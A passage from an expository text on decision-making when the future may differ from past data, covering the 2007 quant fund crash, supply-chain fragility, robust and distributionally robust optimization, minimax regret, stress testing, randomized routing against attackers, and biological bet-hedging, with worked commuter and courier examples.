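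Khandani and Lo hypothesize that at least one large fund had to sell quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. Its trades moved prices against every fund with similar positions, forcing those funds to sell too. Suppose a fund has $100 million of capital and holds $800 million of positions, and its lenders allow at most eight times its capital. If it loses $16 million, its limit falls to $672 million, so it must close about 16% of its positions. Those trades move prices further against the other funds.

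The daily returns in the last column add up to a 27% loss by Thursday evening for a fund that kept its positions, but only a 4% loss by Friday evening. If the fund had closed half its positions on Thursday evening, it would have lost about 16% over the last four days of the week. Most of that loss would have come from having to sell before Friday's recovery.

The funds held similar positions even though no one coordinated them. Khandani and Lo explain that funds that apply similar methods to the same historical data find the same patterns, and that many of them also used the same commercial risk software.

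Crowding had made the strategy more fragile long before that week. As more money went into such funds, the simulated strategy's average return before trading costs fell from 0.57% a day in 1998 to 0.13% in 2007. To earn as much in 2007 as in 1998, a fund would have needed positions more than four times as large for each dollar of capital.

The strategy's record showed no sign of this. In August 1998, when Russia's default caused huge losses at bond funds, the same strategy was almost unaffected. But there was less money in the strategy then and probably less borrowing behind it, and fewer firms ran both bond and stock strategies, so losses in one were less likely to force sales in the other. A planner who overlooked these differences could have taken the 1998 result as proof that the strategy would survive a crisis in another market.

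Khandani and Lo (2008), in a follow-up also called *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, used records of individual trades and found signs that the selling began in July and continued until the end of the year, and that traders who normally buy from hurried sellers began pulling back on 8 August. They also cite an analyst, Rothman, who concluded that the funds' risk models understated the danger because they did not allow for the funds "creating our own contagion".

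Both papers describe their explanation as tentative because it rests on simulated strategies, but Friday's rebound is good evidence for it. If the strategy had simply stopped working, there would have been no reason for prices to recover so fast.

### When everyone takes the same detour

On roads, crowding makes a closure worse because the displaced drivers fill up the alternative route. Suppose the surface road takes 40 minutes with up to 500 drivers, and each driver beyond that adds 0.06 minutes to everyone's trip. If the tunnel closes and all 1,000 commuters hear about it before they leave, they all take the surface road, and the trip takes 70 minutes. The closure adds 40 minutes to each tunnel user's trip, when it would have added 10 if the surface road had enough room for everyone.

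Splitting the commuters evenly between the two roads beforehand would not shorten the trip on the day of the closure, because all 1,000 would still end up on the surface road. The 500 who always use it would lose 30 minutes, even though their own road stayed open. If everyone can reroute, more room on the surface road or a third way to work would help.

In supply chains too, a surge in demand for some goods can cause queues at ports that delay shipments of unrelated goods (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2022, *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*).

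### Backups that fail together

In Elliott and colleagues' main model, a network can collapse even when every firm has backup suppliers and no supplier has a capacity limit. Each firm needs *m* different inputs and has *n* possible suppliers for each one. Each supply relationship works with probability *x*, independently of the others. It may fail because of a strike, a lost shipment or a misunderstanding about an order.

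Let *r* be the probability that a supplier is able to produce. It then delivers with probability *xr*, and all *n* suppliers of an input fail with probability (1 − *xr*)^*n*. The firm needs at least one delivery of every input, so the probability that it can produce is

[1 − (1 − *xr*)^*n*]^*m*.

The suppliers need inputs from their own suppliers, so the formula applies again at each stage of the chain. The table gives the share of firms that can produce when each firm needs two inputs and has two suppliers for each input. Firms at the start of the chain need no special inputs and always produce.

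| Chance that a relationship works | After 5 stages | After 10 stages | After 15 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 85% | 90% | 87% | 87% |
| 80% | 74% | 42% | less than 0.1% |

In a very long chain, the share of firms that can produce drops from 79% to almost zero when *x* falls just below 27/32, or about 84%. Slightly less reliable relationships make a few more suppliers fail, which makes more of their customers fail, and the backups fail for the same reason. In short chains, the decline is more gradual.

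The cliff matters mainly if firms operate near it, so Elliott and colleagues let each firm decide how much to spend on making its relationships more reliable, for example by visiting suppliers or checking odd orders. If production is very profitable compared with this spending, firms spend enough to be safe. If it is not profitable enough, they spend nothing and the network produces almost nothing. In the range between, firms' own choices put the network right at the edge of the cliff. The proof covers firms that need at least three inputs, and the numerical results for two inputs look the same.

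Firms end up near the cliff because each one weighs only its own profits. A firm with several reliable suppliers can save money by spending less on each relationship, and it gets little of the benefit that its own reliability brings to its customers and their customers. Near the cliff, a little more spending by everyone would do enormous good, so a designer choosing for the whole network would always spend more. A planner that advised each firm separately would not solve the problem, because any extra spending would cost that firm more than it gained.

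A small general change, such as tighter credit or slower courts, can then make the whole network fail. Firms may foresee this and still spend too little to prevent it, because each would rather leave the cost to others.

Divided control had the opposite effect in the forest with many owners. Each owner's firebreaks protected that owner first, whereas most of the protection a firm pays for in the supply network goes to others.

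The cliff disappears if each firm needs only one specialized input; output then declines continuously. It also disappears if firms can buy from any working supplier in an open market. With two inputs, two orders for each, and an 80% chance that each order succeeds, 92% of firms could still produce.

Elliott and colleagues give real examples of disruptions that spread, but their paper is theoretical and does not measure how close any industry is to its cliff. Firms would find this hard to work out themselves. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, Toyota tried to map its suppliers. It reached the tenth level and listed 400,000 items, but never finished.

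## How can a planner optimize for futures unlike the past, and what does that cost?

When past data may be a poor guide to the future, a planner can look for an option that would still do well if conditions became worse than the data suggests. Such an option usually performs somewhat worse in ordinary conditions, a loss that operations researchers call the price of robustness.

### Three rules for one commuter

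Robust optimization considers a set of values that an uncertain quantity might take and picks the option with the best worst-case result. If the set includes a closed tunnel, the worst trip takes 90 minutes by the tunnel route and 40 by the surface road, so the planner recommends the surface road. The rule ignores probabilities, so the recommendation would be the same even if the tunnel closed only once a century.

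Distributionally robust optimization brings probabilities back. The planner chooses an ambiguity set, which is a collection of possible probability distributions, and solves

min over options *x* of [max over distributions *Q* in the set of the expected cost of *x* under *Q*].

If the set contains every closure rate from zero to a limit *L*, the tunnel's worst average is 30 + 60*L* minutes, and the planner moves everyone out of the tunnel once *L* exceeds one in six. A hundred clear days give a limit of 3%, so the worst average is 31.8 minutes and everyone stays in the tunnel. Everyone leaves if the limit is 50%, because the worst average is then 60 minutes.

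A third rule, minimax regret, compares each option with the one that would have been best in hindsight. A commuter on the surface road regrets 10 minutes if the tunnel is open, while one in the tunnel regrets 50 if it is closed. A planner that has to give everyone the same route and wants to minimize the largest possible regret will therefore choose the surface road.

The last two rules can lead to different choices. If closure rates of up to 25% are possible, the tunnel's worst average is 45 minutes, 5 more than the surface road's, so the distributionally robust planner picks the surface road. A planner using minimax regret keeps commuters in the tunnel, because the tunnel's largest regret is those 5 minutes, while the surface road's is 10 if the tunnel never closes. This planner switches only when *L* is above one in three, because regret includes missed savings as well as losses.

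A drawback of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody should take can change the recommendation. Suppose closure rates of up to 50% are possible, so the largest regret is 20 minutes for the tunnel and 10 for the surface road. Now add an express bus that takes 15 minutes when the tunnel is open and 130 when it is shut. The surface road's largest regret rises to 25 minutes, the tunnel's stays at 20, and the bus's is 32.5, so the planner switches its recommendation from the surface road to the tunnel.

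None of these rules accounts for how likely the new regime is. A planner with even a rough estimate can do better by weighing what the hedge loses under the old regime against what it gains under the new one. The surface road takes 10 minutes a day longer while the tunnel is reliable and saves 20 a day if the closure rate jumps to 50%, so on average it saves time only if the chance of the new regime is above one in three. The forest designer gave up far less to hedge, by moving some firebreaks, whereas a commuter has to take one road or the other.

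### A budget for bad surprises

The most cautious robust models assume that every uncertain quantity takes its worst value at once. Bertsimas and Sim proposed a less cautious model in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). The planner sets a budget, Γ, for how many quantities can take their worst values at once, and protects against any combination within it. *Robust Combinatorial Optimization Problems Under Budgeted Interdiction Uncertainty* (2023) calls this a significant breakthrough and lists uses in portfolio management, wine grape harvesting and furniture production.

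Take a courier with a 480-minute shift. Each stop takes 10 minutes on average but can take anywhere from 5 to 15. With a budget of Γ, the courier can schedule *n* stops as long as

10*n* + 5Γ ≤ 480.

If the delays at different stops are independent and symmetric around the average, the chance of finishing late is at most exp(−Γ² / 2*n*).

| Budget Γ | Stops scheduled | Price of robustness | Chance of finishing late |
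|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | none | about 50% |
| 10 | 43 | 10% | at most 31% |
| 16 | 40 | 17% | at most 4% |
| 20 | 38 | 21% | at most 0.5% |
| 32 (every stop) | 32 | 33% | 0 |

Full protection reduces deliveries by a third, while a budget of 20 reduces them by about a fifth and still makes lateness very unlikely. The budget can be well below the number of stops because slow and quick stops mostly cancel out.

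Variations in stop times don't cancel out if snow slows down the whole city. The 38-stop schedule still works if stops average 12.6 minutes, but if every stop takes 15 minutes, the courier finishes an hour and a half late. A regime change often moves many quantities in the same direction like this. A budget that assumes delays are independent will then be much too small, and the low price of robustness in the table will be misleading.

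A larger budget doesn't always give more protection either. *Effective Budget of Uncertainty for Classes of Robust Optimization* (2019) shows that in some problems the best solution stops changing once Γ passes a threshold. In the commuter example, the only thing that can go wrong is a tunnel closure, so a budget of one already sends everyone to the surface road.

### Why a little caution can be cheap

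Robustness costs much less when the planner can adjust a decision by small amounts. Suppose a farmer who plants an amount of land *x* earns a profit of (2 + *e*)*x* − *x*² thousand dollars, where *e* is a price surprise with mean zero and standard deviation one. The expected profit is 2*x* − *x*², which is highest at *x* = 1, and the variance is *x*².

| Amount planted | Expected profit | Variance of profit |
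|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Planting 10% less than the amount that maximizes expected profit lowers expected profit by 1% and its variance by 19%. The expected profit curve is flat at its maximum, so a small cut in planting loses almost no profit, but it reduces the variance right away. Each further cut loses more expected profit for the variance it removes.

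Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, proved a general version of this. Their planner maximizes

min over *Q* of [expected reward under *Q* + (1/*δ*) × distance of *Q* from the past data],

where *δ* sets the amount of robustness. When *δ* is small, distributions far from the data carry a heavy penalty, so the planner guards only against small errors. The problem is then almost the same as maximizing the average reward minus a multiple of its variance. As *δ* rises from zero, the variance on new data falls roughly in proportion to *δ*, while the average falls only in proportion to *δ*², apart from a small term that shrinks as data accumulate.

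They illustrated this with a portfolio of ten US industries, using only 50 months of returns. By their estimate, a *δ* of 3 cut the variance of the investor's utility by 42% and lowered its average by 0.07%. In a model for diagnosing breast cancer, a *δ* of 0.2 cut the variance by about 33% and improved the average by 1.1%.

Robustness improved the average in the second case, but in the portfolio case every level of robustness lowered it, so a planner choosing *δ* by its average on held-out data would choose zero. Judging by the average can also favor optimistic planning, which assumes that errors in the data will turn out in the planner's favor. *A data-driven approach to beating SAA out-of-sample* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2021) shows that, with a moderate amount of data, either some cautious decision or some optimistic one generally has a better average on new data than the ordinary optimum.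 But the optimistic decision is always more sensitive to errors in the model, so a planner that judges robustness by average results alone can end up more fragile than if it had ignored robustness.

### Where cheap caution fails

The proof requires a decision that the planner can change by small amounts and a reward that varies smoothly with it. A single commuter's choice doesn't meet this condition, because leaving the tunnel lengthens the trip from 30 minutes to 40 at once, but a planner with many users can move only some of them. The theory also covers only small values of *δ*. In the experiments, larger values reduced variance by less and less and lost more reward.

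A more serious limit is that the planner in this proof can only change the weights of outcomes that have already happened. If the tunnel was open on all 100 recorded days, every reweighting of those days still gives an average of 30 minutes, so no value of *δ* will move anyone to the surface road. With a single closure in the record, the planner would leave the tunnel only if it let that day count for almost 17 times its share of the record.

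Low variance in the past record can even lead a cautious planner to choose a risk that the record doesn't show. Suppose the record of the three-outcome market (crashes, ordinary years and booms) happens to contain no crash. Stocks would return 7.8% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 9.4 percentage points. The portfolio that in effect sells crash insurance would return 7.2%, with a standard deviation of only 1.7. A planner that looked only at averages would choose stocks, but a slightly cautious one would choose the insurance-selling portfolio. Both portfolios lose 40% in a crash, so the cautious planner would give up 0.6 percentage points of average return without getting any protection against a crash.

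### How wide should the ambiguity set be?

Researchers often make the set just wide enough to contain the true distribution with 90%, 95% or 99% probability. Gotoh and colleagues object that these confidence levels have nothing to do with the decision. In their portfolio example, the three levels correspond to values of *δ* between 55 and 63, well within the range where extra caution sacrifices a lot of expected utility and achieves little. When they tested the portfolios on three later periods of 50 months, the ones based on confidence levels had low variance but gave up substantial expected utility.

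Their alternative is to estimate the trade-off from the data, using a method called the bootstrap:

1. Draw a new dataset of the same size at random from the record, so that some months appear twice and others not at all.
2. Find the best decision for that dataset at each of several values of *δ*.
3. Measure the average and variance of each decision's reward on the original record.
4. Repeat many times, average the results, and choose a *δ* beyond which further reductions in variance become expensive.

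For the ten industries, this gave a *δ* of about 2 to 5. In the later periods, both the average and the variance fell as *δ* rose, which is the trade-off the theory predicts.

Both approaches measure how far a limited sample might be from the distribution that produced it. That distance shrinks as data accumulate, even if a new regime remains just as likely, so a planner that relies on either approach becomes less protected against regime change the longer the old regime lasts. In the tunnel example, a planner using a confidence set based on the 100 clear days would move no one to the surface road unless the set were wide enough to miss the truth only once in 80 million cases.

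The planner has to get the width from another source, such as the histories of other tunnels or the judgment of engineers. This is easier if it works backwards from the decision, because it then only has to determine whether closures could plausibly exceed one day in six. If similar tunnels have closed on at most 10% of days in their worst years, commuters can keep using this one. If some have closed on half of days, the planner should seriously consider the hedge and estimate how likely such a period is.

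Other sets allow outcomes missing from the record. One common kind uses the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the average amount by which the planner would have to move past outcomes to turn one distribution into another. This lets a 30-minute trip become a 90-minute one. But an extra hour on one day in six and an extra ten minutes every day are equally far from the record, because both add ten minutes on average. A fire could cause the first and a lower speed limit the second. One may be far more likely than the other, but the distance alone doesn't show which.

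### When part of the shift is known

The opposite complaint is that a set wide enough to include a new regime will include so many others that the planner never does anything useful. *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (Cai, Jiang and Li, 2024) shows how this happens and how knowing what stays the same can prevent it.

In a simplified version of their example, a trader sees a signal, then bets that a price will rise, bets that it will fall, or stays out. The price change equals the signal plus noise, and the trader bets only when at least 80% sure of the direction. In the old regime, the signal averages zero and has the same variance as the noise. The trader stays out 60% of the time.

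In the new regime, the signal is higher on average but just as reliable. A trader who knows this can keep using it, and the direction is now clearer. By Cai and colleagues' formula, the trader stays out 40% of the time after a shift of one standard deviation and 12% after a shift of two. A trader who doesn't know what has changed, and guards against every shift of that size, must also allow for the signal having become misleading. This trader stays out roughly 90% of the time or more after the smaller shift and at least 95% after the larger one.

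Statisticians call this covariate shift, where the mix of circumstances changes but the relationship between circumstances and outcomes does not. In label shift, the mix of outcomes changes, but each outcome still comes with the same signs. For example, a diagnostic model faces label shift when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same.

Suppose the tunnel floods easily, so it closes on 25% of wet days but only 1% of dry ones. In the past, 5% of days were wet, so the overall closure rate was 2.2%. If the climate changes and 40% of days are wet, the planner can estimate the new rate by counting each past wet day 8 times (40/5) and each dry day 0.63 times (60/95). This gives a closure rate of 10.6% and an average trip of 36.4 minutes, so the tunnel is still better than the surface road. Recommending the surface road on wet days and the tunnel on dry ones lowers the average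 to 34.4 minutes. A planner that guarded against a possible 25% closure rate without using the weather would have sent everyone to the surface road every day.

With many circumstances instead of one, a planner can't compute these weights by hand. One method is to train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If there are equal numbers of both, and the classifier gives a case an 80% chance of being new, the case should count four times, because 80% is four times 20%. The planner needs data on the circumstances in the new regime but not on the outcomes, so a weather forecast could be enough.

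Cai and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which the averages of several circumstances each shifted by one standard deviation. They wanted a set that would contain the true value 80% of the time.

| Number of circumstances | Actual coverage, ignoring the shift | Actual coverage, weights from a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 78% |
| 4 | 55% | 81% |
| 8 | 42% | 83% |

Extreme weights make the result depend on a few past cases, so they require a lot of data. Even if the weights are perfectly accurate, Cai and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that the error in coverage is at most the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, divided by one more than the number of cases used to set the width. In the flooding example the ratio is about 12.7, so the limit is about 13 percentage points with 100 days of data and about 1 point with 1,000.

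The simulation favored the method because the relationship between circumstances and outcomes stayed the same. For the tumor detectors that relied on stain color, color became less informative at the new hospital, and reweighting the old images would not have corrected this. Reweighting also doesn't help with circumstances that never occurred in the record. A planner that wrongly assumes covariate shift may underestimate its risk and therefore take more risk than one that makes no assumption.

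### Stress scenarios and the decisions they test

A planner can also simulate conditions absent from past data by transforming the data instead of reweighting them, as Cheng and colleagues describe. The planner applies a rule that changes each recorded outcome, then treats the results as a sample from a possible future. With a suitable rule, outcomes that used to occur together still do.

For a shop, the rule might raise every past day's demand by 20 units. Suppose past demand was equally likely to be anything from 80 to 120 units, each missed sale costs $3 and each leftover unit costs $1. The best order is then the 75th percentile of demand, since 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. This is 110 units under the old distribution and 130 under the new one. For the tunnel, the planner could take real days of traffic and simulate a closure on some of them, leaving the rain and the school run unchanged.

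Generative models, the kind of AI that produces images and text, can learn more complicated rules. They can also search for the transformation that most harms the planner's current choice while staying close to the record. Cheng and colleagues want these scenarios to be "adverse but plausible", but someone still has to decide what is plausible. If nobody thinks of a fire, a model that stays close to a record without closures is unlikely to produce a closure.

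A search for harmful scenarios also needs the right definition of harm. Suppose snow adds 20 minutes to both of the commuter's routes. The planner's forecasts are badly wrong, but the tunnel is still 10 minutes faster, so the recommendation is still right. If closures instead raise the tunnel's average to 45 minutes while the surface road stays at 40, the forecasts are less wrong, but everyone in the tunnel loses 5 minutes a trip compared with the surface road. A stress test based on the largest forecast errors would pick the snow, even though only the closures make the recommendation wrong.

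*Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift* (Ren, Byun and Wilder, 2024) gives the example of an emergency room with a limited supply of a treatment. Some patients' outcomes are hard to predict, but these patients almost never need the treatment. Others are easier to predict, but their need for it varies a lot. A test based on prediction errors would use a day full of the first kind as its worst case, even though almost any decision would do. Allocating the treatment would be much harder on a day full of the second kind, because small errors could send it to the wrong people.

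Ren and colleagues measured the difference with US census data. Models predicted who had a low income or no job, and a simulated agency used the predictions to help a limited number of people in each state. The researchers then searched for the population changes that would do the most harm according to various measures. In one case, the change that caused the most misclassifications did only 14% as much harm to the agency's decisions as the change that harmed those decisions most. A test based on accuracy would have underestimated the worst-case harm by a factor of about seven.

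This was only one of many combinations of task and measure, and the worst population often differed considerably from one measure to another. Even a small change in the task, such as making help cost more for some people than for others, could change which population was worst. A planner therefore has to stress-test the specific choice it makes, with the alternatives its users actually have.

### Setting a target instead of a set

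Choosing the width of an ambiguity set is difficult partly because the width has no everyday meaning. Robust satisficing avoids the choice by asking for an acceptable level of performance instead. Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, define it as follows. The planner sets a target *τ* for the expected loss in current conditions. For each option, it finds the smallest number *κ* for which

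expected loss under *Q* ≤ *τ* + *κ* × (distance of *Q* from current conditions)

holds for every distribution *Q*. It then chooses the option with the lowest *κ*. They call *κ* fragility, but it measures how fast an option can deteriorate beyond the target, not how much more it loses than the alternatives.

Adding a third route to the commuter example shows how this differs from a worst-case rule. Under current conditions the tunnel never closes, so its closure rate measures the distance from those conditions. The target is 36 minutes.

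| Route | Time when the tunnel is open | Time when it is closed | *κ* for a 36-minute target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 30 | 90 | 54 |
| Riverside road | 34 | 64 | 28 |
| Surface road | 40 | 40 | misses the target |

The planner picks the riverside road, whose average never exceeds 36 minutes by more than 0.28 minutes for each percentage point of closures. It would make the same choice for any target from 34 minutes up to just under 40. A distributionally robust planner would choose the riverside road only with a closure-rate limit between about 13% and 20%. Most commuters would find it much easier to name an acceptable trip time than to choose a number in that range.

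Even with a target, the planner has to make judgments about the future. The guarantee covers every closure rate, including a tunnel that never reopens, so unlikely extremes can determine which route the planner picks. If closures stay at 5%, the riverside road averages 35.5 minutes and the tunnel 33. The target can also be too strict or too loose. With a target below 34 minutes, only the tunnel qualifies, and at 40 minutes or more, the planner picks the surface road however rare closures are.

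Cetinkaya and colleagues use the satisficing method to weight several trained models when combining their predictions, allowing for changes in how common each type of example is. On TREC, a collection of questions that models sort by type, some models started with high accuracy but got worse quickly as the mix of questions changed, while others started lower but stayed steady. A worst-case method chose a combination that included fragile models, and its accuracy collapsed along with theirs. The satisficing combination gave more weight to steady models and stayed accurate. Across several datasets, the satisficing method did better than established robust methods.

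The result also connects satisficing to the earlier finding about variance, because when the target is only slightly looser than current performance, *κ* is roughly the variance of the error across types of example, divided by twice the slack between the target and current performance. A model that is moderately good at every type therefore tends to have a lower *κ* than one that is excellent at common types and poor at rare ones. As with the reweighted tunnel records, though, the calculation covers only types of example already in the data.

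## Should a planner give all its users the same answer?

A single commuter has to take one road or the other, but a planner with 1,000 commuters can hedge by sending some of them on each road. This can greatly reduce the damage on the worst day. It lowers the average damage only in some circumstances, and it gives some people a slower trip every day.

### Three routes and one cut

Suppose three separate routes take 30, 32 and 35 minutes. On any day, an accident or an attack may block one route and add 60 minutes for everyone on it.

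| How the planner divides its users | Average trip on an ordinary day | Average trip after the worst cut |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the fastest route | 30 | 90 |
| Half on each of the two fastest | 31 | 61 |
| A third on each | 32.3 | 52.3 |

No other division has a lower worst case than the equal split. Let *M* be the share of users on the busiest route, which can't be less than a third. If *M* is at most a half, the quickest arrangement puts *M* on each of the two faster routes and the rest on the slowest, so the ordinary average is

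30*M* + 32*M* + 35(1 − 2*M*) = 35 − 8*M*.

A cut on the busiest route adds 60*M* minutes, bringing the total to 35 + 52*M*. This is lowest when *M* is a third. If *M* is more than half, the worst case is at least 32 + 58*M*, which is over 61 minutes.

The second route provides most of the protection. Moving half the users to it adds one minute to the ordinary average and cuts the worst case by 29 minutes. Using the third route as well adds another 1.3 minutes to the average and cuts the worst case by only 8.7 more.

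### What the worst case leaves out

The table doesn't show how often cuts happen or what causes them. Suppose accidents cut a route on 3% of days, affecting each route equally often. Every user then has a 1% chance of losing an hour, whichever route they take, so the expected loss from cuts is 0.6 minutes a trip with or without a split. But the equal split adds 2.3 minutes to the ordinary trip.

The planner gets only steadier losses in return. If everyone takes one route, all the users lose an hour on 1% of days, whereas with the equal split a third of them lose an hour on 3% of days. The split reduces the standard deviation of the average delay from 6.0 minutes to 3.4. No commuter's own risk changes, so the reduction matters only to someone who cares about the total. A hospital, for example, may cope when a third of its nurses are late but not when all of them are.

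In the hospital's case, the harm grows faster than the number of people delayed, so splitting lowers the expected harm as well as its variance. The same is true when detours get crowded. Suppose stranded drivers have to queue for a separate detour, and the delay is 60 minutes when everyone is stranded but only 20 when a third are. Only one cut in three hits any given route, so the average user's expected loss per cut is 20 minutes if everyone takes the same route and 6.7 minutes with the equal split. The split is still worthwhile only if cuts happen on more than 17.5% of days. It wouldn't help if everyone ended up on the same detour anyway, as when the tunnel closes and all the commuters crowd onto the surface road.

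The case for splitting is much stronger when an attacker always targets the busiest route. If the attacker strikes on a share *c* of days, the average trip takes 30 + 60*c* minutes with everyone on the fastest route, 31 + 30*c* with the two-way split and 32.3 + 20*c* with equal thirds. The planner should keep everyone on the fastest route if attacks come on fewer than 3.3% of days, use two routes between 3.3% and 13.3%, and use all three above that.

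### An attacker who has to guess

A planner can also split one user's trips at random. Suppose a courier makes one trip a day, an attacker cuts one of the three routes each day, and neither sees the other's choice in advance. If the courier always takes the fastest route, the attacker will learn to cut it, and the trip will take 90 minutes. If the courier instead picks each route with a probability of one third, the trip averages 52.3 minutes whichever route the attacker cuts, the same as for a group of users split equally. Game theorists call a plan that picks among options with set probabilities a mixed strategy.

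The attacker's best plan is also mixed. It cuts the 30-minute route 37% of the time, the 32-minute route 34% and the 35-minute route 29%. Every route then averages 52.3 minutes, so the courier can't gain by favoring any of them.

Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Orlin (2013), in *On the power of randomization in network interdiction*, studied how an attacker can use randomness in larger networks. A shipper wants to send as much material as possible through a network whose links have limited capacity, and an attacker removes Γ links. In the usual interdiction problem, the shipper sees the damage before choosing routes. In their version, the attacker picks the links at random, and the shipper knows the probabilities but must commit to its shipments before learning which links are gone.

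They prove that exactly as much gets through, on average, as when the attacker sees the shipper's whole plan before striking. The attacker therefore gains as much from being unpredictable as from spying. The proof combines a standard theorem about games of this type with the fact that a shipper can divide its shipments. If the shipper tosses a coin to decide which of two bridges will carry everything, it delivers no more on average than if it sends half over each, so it gains nothing from randomizing. The best split therefore doesn't depend on secrecy, and a planner could publish it without making its users worse off.

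A second theorem shows that this attacker's random attacks can't reduce deliveries below 1/(Γ + 1) of what the shipper could send if it saw the damage in time. Bertsimas and colleagues use a simple network to show that this bound can't be improved. In a version with one attack, 100 narrow roads, each able to carry one truck, lead to a river with two wide bridges. If the trucks can see the damage first, the attacker's best option is to close one road, and 99 trucks get through. If they have to commit to routes first, the attacker closes a bridge at random and only 50 get through on average.

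For a shipper that has to commit, splitting trucks evenly over the bridges guarantees those 50 deliveries, whereas sending every truck over one bridge could mean none. A computer can quickly find the best split against one attack, even in a large network, but with two or more attacks the problem is NP-hard if each shipment has to stick to its planned route.

### One commuter in six

A planner may also want to split its users because it can't tell which option will be better. If the tunnel may be about to close for good, a planner using minimax regret picks the surface road if it has to send everyone the same way. The largest regret there is 10 minutes, compared with 50 for the tunnel. Splitting users between the two routes reduces the largest regret slightly further.

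If a share *x* of commuters take the tunnel, the average regret is 10(1 − *x*) minutes when the tunnel is open and 50*x* when it is closed. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at *x* = 1/6. Sending one commuter in six through the tunnel therefore lowers the maximum average regret from 10 minutes to 8.3.

This is a case of a general formula from Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*. Suppose an established option has a known value *W*, and the value of another lies somewhere between *L* and *U*. If *W* is between those limits, the share of people who should get the uncertain option is

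(*U* − *W*) / (*U* − *L*).

For the tunnel, counting minutes as negative values, this is (−30 + 40) / (−30 + 90) = 1/6. Better information changes the share. If engineers are sure the tunnel will close on at most 25% of days, its average trip takes at most 45 minutes and the share rises to two-thirds. If they are sure it will close on at most one day in six, everyone should take it.

The saving of 1.7 minutes is small, and this split wastes a lot of time if the tunnel stays open, because five commuters in six take the slower road. A planner with even a rough idea of the probabilities has little reason to split. Expected trip time changes linearly with the share of commuters on each road, so sending everyone by the road with the lower expected time is at least as good as any split, unless crowding or an attacker makes the relationship nonlinear.

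Manski illustrates the choice with an imaginary disease, x-pox, that kills everyone who doesn't get effective treatment. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. If a health agency gives everyone the same treatment, the whole community either lives or dies. If it gives half the people each treatment, half are certain to survive. When both treatments are equally likely to work, the expected number of survivors is the same under either policy, and Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either.

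The argument for splitting becomes stronger if people fall ill in two waves, because giving each treatment to half of the first wave shows which one will save everyone in the second. Manski gives an example where learning takes longer, in which a school district is considering a summer program. Its students complete 2.7 years of high school on average without the program and could complete anything from 0 to 4 with it, so the formula assigns 32.5% of them to it. As results come in over the next four years, the range narrows and the share assigned to the program rises to 40%, 50%, 70% and finally 100%.

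In both examples, experience eventually shows which option is better. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) summarizes research on when such rules split people between options. If enough data would reveal the better option, minimizing the largest average regret gives everyone the same one. If even unlimited data would not reveal it, the rule may or may not split people. A possible regime change creates this second situation, because no number of clear days shows how often the tunnel will close after the change. A planner that squares its regrets, so that large mistakes count for more, splits people even when enough data would reveal the better option.

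### Seeds, nests and bets

Biologists call a strategy that gives up some average growth to avoid a disaster bet-hedging. Cohen (1966), in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment*, worked out the best strategy for an annual plant, whose seeds can either sprout in a given year or stay dormant in the soil. Law and Xue (2023), in *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment*, use a simple version of the model. A seed that sprouts in a good year produces *Y* new seeds, and one that sprouts in a bad year produces none. A dormant seed survives the year with probability *V*. If a share *p* of years are good and a share *q* of seeds sprout, the long-run growth rate is

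*p* log[(1 − *q*)*V* + *qY*] + (1 − *p*) log[(1 − *q*)*V*].

We use logarithms because growth multiplies from year to year. The best share of seeds to sprout is (*pY* − *V*) / (*Y* − *V*), or zero if that is negative. The table uses Law and Xue's values of *Y* = 4 and *V* = 0.9, and assumes half of all years are good.

| Share of seeds that sprout | Seeds multiply in a good year by | In a bad year by | Average of the two | Long-run growth per year |
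|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −10% |
| 35% (the best share) | 2.0 | 0.58 | 1.29 | +8% |
| All | 4.0 | 0 | 2.0 | extinct after one bad year |

Rees (1994) points out that a plant whose seeds never stay dormant has the highest average growth but dies out the first time reproduction fails. A planner that ranked plants by average growth would pick this plant. When each sprouted seed yields very many new seeds, the best share of seeds to sprout each year is close to the frequency of good years.

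Desert Laboratory's *bet hedging seed banks* provides some field evidence. In 21 years of records from Tumamoc Hill in Arizona, desert plants that were more sensitive to rainfall had fewer of their seeds sprout each year.

Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, show how a good record can mislead in such a setting. In their simulation, animals nest in a valley or on a plateau. In the 75% of generations that are sunny, valley nests produce three offspring each and plateau nests fail. Rain reverses this. Each type of animal has its own fixed probability of choosing the valley and starts with 10 members.

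| Generation | Always nests in the valley | Nests there 90% of the time | Nests there 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,430 | 1,020 | 48 |
| 13 | 15,943,230 | 435 | 31,149 |
| 14 | 0 | 1,155 | 69,954 |
| 25 | 0 | 7,203,495 | 173,996,290 |

The type that always chose the valley led for 13 generations, then vanished in the first generation when rain fell on its nests. The type whose choices matched the weather's probabilities grew fastest in the long run.

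The table needs a correction to be a fair picture of that collapse, because rain had already reduced other types in earlier generations.

The published figures imply that each type had separate weather. In generation 7, the type that chose the valley 90% of the time shrank as if it had rained, while the type that always chose the valley tripled. The chance of 13 sunny generations in a row is about 2%, so the type that always chose the valley would usually have died out much sooner.

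Mixing helps here because the same weather hits all the animals of a type at once. Brennan and Lo show that if each animal faced independent weather, the type that always chose the valley would grow fastest, since three-quarters of its nests would succeed in every generation.

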